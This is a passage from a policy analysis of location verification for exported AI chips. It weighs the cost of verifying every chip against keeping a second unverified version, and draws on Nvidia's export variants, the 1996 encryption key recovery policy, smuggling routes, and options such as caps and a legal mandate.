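(feature cost + buyer discount) × chips sold where no license is needed < cost of keeping a second version

The feature cost and buyer discount are the same as the verification cost and discount in the earlier licensing formula. A second version costs money because the seller has to test, stock, document and support it separately. The rule counts only chips that need no license, because easier licensing can repay the cost on the others.

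Suppose a chipmaker sells 1 million such chips a year and would spend $20 million a year on a second version.

| Feature cost plus discount, per chip | Cost of verifying all 1 million | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 million | $20 million | Verify every chip |
| $20 | $20 million | $20 million | No difference |
| $500 | $500 million | $20 million | Keep two versions |

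The break-even point of $20 is less than 0.1% of the price of a $25,000 chip. Engineering costs alone probably wouldn't reach it, since a network of trusted servers for a million chips is estimated to cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year. But at the higher estimate, a discount of more than $7.50 per chip would make it cheaper to sell two versions than one. Lost sales have the same effect as a discount. If the seller earns $15,000 on each chip and loses one sale in a thousand because of monitoring, the average loss is $15 a chip.

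Even a mild dislike of monitoring among buyers may therefore decide whether exporters sell both versions. The seller's size also matters. A chipmaker that sold only 20,000 chips a year where no license is needed would break even at $1,000 a chip, so it might verify all its chips in conditions where Nvidia would keep two versions.

The rule fits software less well. Nvidia could ship the same firmware on every chip and switch on the location check only for customers who need it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, who says the key needed for location checks is already embedded in Nvidia's processors. The "second version" would then be little more than a setting and a list of enrolled customers. If keeping that list cost $1 million a year, the break-even point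 would fall to $1 a chip, and Nvidia could include the feature on a million chips but activate it on only 50,000.

A dormant location check has some value to regulators. If BIS extended its license requirement to India, for example, operators there could switch on the check without replacing their chips. But customers who distrust the feature may still worry that someone will turn it on later. BIS would also need to count the chips that actually reply, rather than all those capable of replying, to know how many it can locate.

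### Nvidia already sells different versions

Nvidia has made separate export versions of its chips before, including the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. After the October 2023 rule restricted both, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H100's computing power. The market was large enough to justify the effort, since China and the other restricted destinations had generated roughly a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue.

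These chips show that Nvidia will maintain a second version when enough sales depend on it. They are weaker evidence about location verification, because the changes made the chips slower, and Nvidia had good reason not to sell slower chips to American customers just to simplify its catalog. That reason may not apply to a location check, which needn't slow a chip down.

A separate version can also become expensive if export rules change. When the US government imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use as planned. A software feature carries much less of this risk because the seller can send the same chip to another country.

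Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, is closer to what a preference for verified chips would produce, because two customers can own identical chips while only one runs the software. Some customers want the software for its monitoring. The chief scientist of Lambda, a US cloud company that tried the service early, told Nvidia that its alerts catch both failures and early warning signs. A buyer like that might need no discount on verified chips, or might even pay more for them, because the location check comes with these alerts.

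Since November 30, 2026, Nvidia has required only certain types of customer to use its verification software. It says a neocloud in Johor must use the software, but a neocloud in Texas need not, and nor must a Malaysian bank that buys the same chips for its own use. Nvidia did this without a licensing preference. Stanciuc reports that the announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. Political pressure, or fear of losing sales altogether, may therefore spread verification further than a licensing reward would, though it hasn't yet led Nvidia to require the software for every customer.

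### How buyers react to the idea of tracking

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking features on exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, it published a longer statement denying that its chips contain kill switches and arguing that such features would be a bad idea.

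The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and the H20 had no mandatory location check. Transformer notes that timed location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill required neither. But it argues that worries about backdoors and worries about tracking create the same problem for Nvidia, because either may lead overseas customers to stop trusting its chips. If so, keeping a separate unverified version wouldn't fully protect Nvidia's sales, since a customer in Shanghai who hears that some Nvidia chips report their location may wonder whether they all do.

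The episode is still poor evidence of how large a discount a Malaysian or Japanese buyer would want. Chinese officials had other reasons to criticize Nvidia, such as wanting to promote Chinese chips, and location checks exist mainly to keep chips out of China. An operator in Johor that wants more chips from the United States has much less reason to object.

Supporters of location checks argue that iPhones can already show their location and that owners can disable stolen ones remotely, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). People accept this, but a phone's owner controls the feature and benefits from it, whereas with an exported chip the seller or a foreign government would be checking on the owner.

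Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds could help show how large the discount is. If those companies keep buying at the same prices, most of them probably don't mind Nvidia's requirement much. However, the license requirement that began 11 days earlier is also disrupting sales in Southeast Asia, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

### The key recovery bargain of 1996

The US government once tried to use easier exports to get companies to build a monitoring feature called key recovery into their products. With key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key that can unlock a customer's encrypted data, and authorized officials can get the key during an investigation.

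At the time, companies could easily export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which was becoming too weak to be useful. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break this way.

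The interim rule that the Federal Register (1996) published on December 30 offered exporters two kinds of easier treatment:

- A company could export a product with key recovery at any key length, under a license exception, after a single government review.
- A company without such a product could export 56-bit encryption for two years, until January 1, 1999, if it submitted a plan to develop one.

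Officials reviewed progress every six months to make sure companies kept their promises. The rule set no limits on encryption within the United States. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) explains that the Clinton administration expected to influence the home market too, because most companies didn't want to pay for separate American and foreign versions. In the model above, this corresponds to sellers choosing a single version.

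Thirty-seven companies submitted plans in the first eight months, and the Commerce Department approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight companies had asked for the review that key recovery products needed, and three products had passed.

Software takes time to write, so the gap isn't surprising after eight months. The terms also encouraged it, because a company with a promising plan could export 56-bit products immediately. A preference for AI chips could avoid this weakness by applying only to chips whose location check already works.

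Ordinary licensing wasn't especially hard for those who used it. In fiscal year 1998, Commerce received 1,753 license applications for encryption, of which it approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned 165 without action, according to the department's account, *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. Companies that expected a refusal may never have applied, so these figures may understate the burden. Still, a 90% approval rate gave many exporters little reason to redesign a product.

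The clearest examples of what exporters sold at home and abroad come from 1996, before the December rule. None of these products was approved under that rule, but they show how companies responded when one market allowed stronger encryption than another.

| Product | United States and Canada | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape Navigator, a web browser | Up to 128-bit keys or stronger in the boxed version; 40-bit in the free download | 40-bit download |
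| Microsoft Windows NT 4 | 40-bit as shipped, though users could add a stronger module | 40-bit as shipped |
| Lotus Notes 4, an email and office program | 64-bit | 64-bit, with 24 bits recoverable by the US government |

Netscape kept two versions, yet most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to download. The National Research Council found that writing a second version cost relatively little and that most of the extra expense came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products. It concluded that export controls pushed large vendors toward a "lowest common denominator" they could sell everywhere.

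That finding supports the idea that sellers prefer one version, but Lotus went the other way. In Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*, a company document describes how the foreign edition worked:

1. The program created a random 64-bit key to protect a message.
2. It encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the US government could read them, and attached the result to the message.
3. The government could unlock the 24 bits and then had to guess only the remaining 40.
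4. Everyone else had to guess all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work.

The receiving program refused to open a message without the attachment, so a user who wanted to remove the government's access had to alter the software at both ends. Data used only by the North American edition did not have the attachment.

Lotus presented this as the best security it could legally offer abroad, and said its earlier work to make the two editions compatible "came at no small cost". IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, as saying the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution".

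Foreign customers bought Lotus Notes, though many didn't know that the US government held part of the keys. A Swedish newspaper story from November 1997, translated in Metzger (1997), in *RISKS 19.52*, reported 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament and 15,000 tax officials. The data security chief at the defense department hadn't known about the scheme, although Lotus had described it publicly almost two years before the story. About 60 companies answered a survey by a Swedish business group, and they firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States. Early sales were therefore a bad guide to how customers would feel once they understood the scheme.

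Companies also found narrow ways to comply with the 1996 rule itself. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* describes an approved system with two layers of encryption. The company held the keys to the strong outer layer and, on a lawful request, removed that layer without handing over the keys. The government then had to break the 40-bit inner layer. There is no count of how many key recovery products companies sold, at home or abroad.

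**Why the policy ended.** The Congressional Research Service reports that most participants expected companies to want spare keys for their stored data, since employees lose passwords. It was less clear whether anyone wanted spare keys for emails or phone calls, which investigators also hoped to access. Customers could also choose foreign products. One survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997. When the rules stopped the US company Network Associates from exporting Pretty Good Privacy, a strong encryption program, it arranged for a Swiss company to build its own version from a published book.

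Commerce argued that foreign products were generally inferior and that US companies still dominated the market. But the administration also gave banks less reason to adopt key recovery by granting them waivers, and in 1998 the Commerce Secretary called the policy's implementation a failure.

From the end of that year, companies could export 56-bit products to most countries without a key recovery plan. By then, a privacy group had shown that it could break a 56-bit key with equipment costing less than $250,000, so the concession was already losing value. In 1999, 257 House members, more than half the chamber, co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls further. The administration announced that September that it would stop requiring key recovery for most strong encryption, and the new rules followed in January 2000.

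Lotus soon dropped its separate editions. According to *US export regulation changes*, customers no longer had to choose among six kits of different strengths. Lotus evidently preferred a single version once the law allowed it to sell a strong one almost everywhere.

The parallel fails on privacy, because a spare key could expose everything a customer wrote, while a timed reply gives only a rough location. Customers should therefore mind location checks much less, provided they believe the checks do nothing else.

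Buyers of encryption also had more alternatives than buyers of AI chips do. Anyone could download an encryption program, and a competent team could write one, but a foreign company can't reproduce an Nvidia chip from published material. Chip buyers are therefore less able to refuse monitoring or demand a discount, at least until Chinese chipmakers catch up.

A second economic difference makes it easier to sell both verified and unverified chips. Lotus had to make its foreign and American editions work together because their users exchanged messages. A data center in Johor doesn't need its chips to match those in Texas, so Nvidia can sell a different version to each at less expense than Lotus could. Key recovery is a warning that companies will promise a feature to gain access to a market and abandon it when they can, but we can't use it to estimate how many AI chips would end up verified.

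### What two versions do to smuggling

If unverified chips are as easy to get as verified ones, a licensing preference could lead thousands of honest buyers to adopt location checks without stopping any smuggling.

In Malaysia, an exception for verified chips would make them easier to get than unverified ones. Suppliers currently need a license to sell any advanced chip to a non-US buyer there, so unverified chips would still be reviewed. The license requirement blocks sales, and the exception would only let honest buyers avoid it. The exception's security benefit depends on officials refusing suspicious orders for unverified chips.

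Smugglers can also go to other countries. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. India isn't among the countries BIS added in November. Suppose licensing stops smugglers from obtaining 10,000 chips they had planned to buy through Malaysia. If they buy 7,500 unverified chips in India instead, smuggling falls by only 2,500.

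Even so, turning down the verified version may be a sign that a buyer plans to divert chips. Suppose a hypothetical country imports 10,000 chips a year, of which smugglers plan to divert 500. The table shows what happens as honest buyers switch to verified chips while the smugglers don't.

| Verified chips bought by honest buyers | Unverified chips left | Share of unverified chips bound for diversion |
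|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 6% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 25% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If inspectors checked unverified chips at random, they would be five times as likely to pick one bound for diversion when 8,000 chips were verified as when none were. When only 2,000 are verified, a buyer's refusal of verification is almost no evidence that the buyer plans to divert chips, because most honest buyers are refusing too. Refusals become useful evidence only once verification is normal, which is another reason the size of the buyer discount matters.

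BIS must also learn about the refusal. It would find out in Malaysia, because the supplier of an unverified chip has to apply for a license there. In India or Japan, the supplier could ship the chip without telling BIS, unless BIS required a notice.

Some buyers will refuse location verification for innocent reasons. A data center may have no internet connection, or a government customer may not want a foreign company to monitor its equipment. BIS could reasonably ask such a buyer for an inspection instead. If it treated every refusal as a sign of guilt, buyers would feel obliged to accept monitoring, and smugglers would have more reason to order verified chips and try to defeat the checks.

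### Ways to reduce the supply of unverified chips

**Tighter caps on unverified chips.** BIS could limit how many unverified chips a company may buy without a license, as *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes for higher-risk countries. This makes unverified chips harder for smugglers to get and can also make it cheaper for the seller to offer one version than two. At $30 a chip, verifying 1 million chips costs $30 million, which is more than the $20 million for a second version. If caps brought 400,000 of those chips under licensing, verifying the other 600,000 would cost $18 million, which is less than the cost of a second version.

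Caps would change a seller's decision only if it were already close. At $500 a chip, a seller would prefer to sell a single version only if BIS left fewer than 40,000 chips outside licensing. Extending caps that far would create a great deal of work for BIS and burden honest buyers in countries with little smuggling.

BIS could limit the preference to exporters that verify every advanced chip they sell abroad. Its China policy already links one market to another by capping exports of each chip model to China at half of that model's US sales.

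This would close the gap if the exporter accepted, but the exporter might refuse. In the earlier example of a Malaysian-owned buyer, a license exception was worth up to about $4,950 a chip after costs, or about $248 million for 50,000 chips. If the exporter also had to verify 1 million license-free chips at $500 each, it would spend $500 million and be better off giving up the preference. BIS would then lose the verification of 50,000 chips that it could have had under a looser rule. If verification cost $100 a chip, the total would be $100 million and the exporter would accept.

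Responsibility is also hard to assign, because Nvidia designs the chips while server makers and distributors export many of them. A distributor could move its verified sales into a separate subsidiary and claim that the subsidiary's whole product range qualified. If BIS tied the condition to Nvidia's product range instead, one company's decision could change the terms for hundreds of exporters.

A chip could be designed to run below full speed until it had proved its location once, at first use. This would catch many chips that smugglers divert between the port and the data center, before monthly checks can begin. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill on operating licenses would take a similar approach.

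The direct cost of failed activations might be modest. If 1% of a million chips took three extra days to activate, and each idle chip cost its owner $72 a day in lost rent, the total would be about $2.2 million. Distrust would probably cost more. A chip that won't work without outside permission comes close to having the kill switch that Nvidia says its chips don't have, and a foreign government might worry that Washington could withhold permission during a dispute. AI Frontiers cautions that chips may need more extensive technical changes before a location-based lock is secure. A smuggler could also activate chips in Malaysia and move them to China a week later, so the system would still need regular checks.

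Congress could require location verification on every exported AI chip, as the Chip Security Act would. Dorsey (2026) favors this approach in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, arguing that Nvidia's voluntary service lacks only a standard requirement to use it. A mandate would stop exporters from offering new unverified chips, including in countries such as India that a regional preference might miss.

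The cost could be anywhere between the model's two cases. A discount of $5 on each of 1 million license-free chips would cost $5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the trade, while a discount of $500 would cost $500 million. But the discount might shrink under a mandate, because buyers could no longer ask for the same Nvidia chip without monitoring. Those who objected strongly would have to buy from a foreign competitor, so part of the cost would come from lost sales instead of lower prices.

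A mandate on new exports would also leave many older chips unverified. Smugglers could buy these second-hand, and the chips' current owners might resist installing new firmware. This problem would fade as the chips aged. At the 40% annual loss of value assumed earlier, a $25,000 chip would be worth about $5,400 after three years. Enough of these old chips together could still train or run useful AI models, though.
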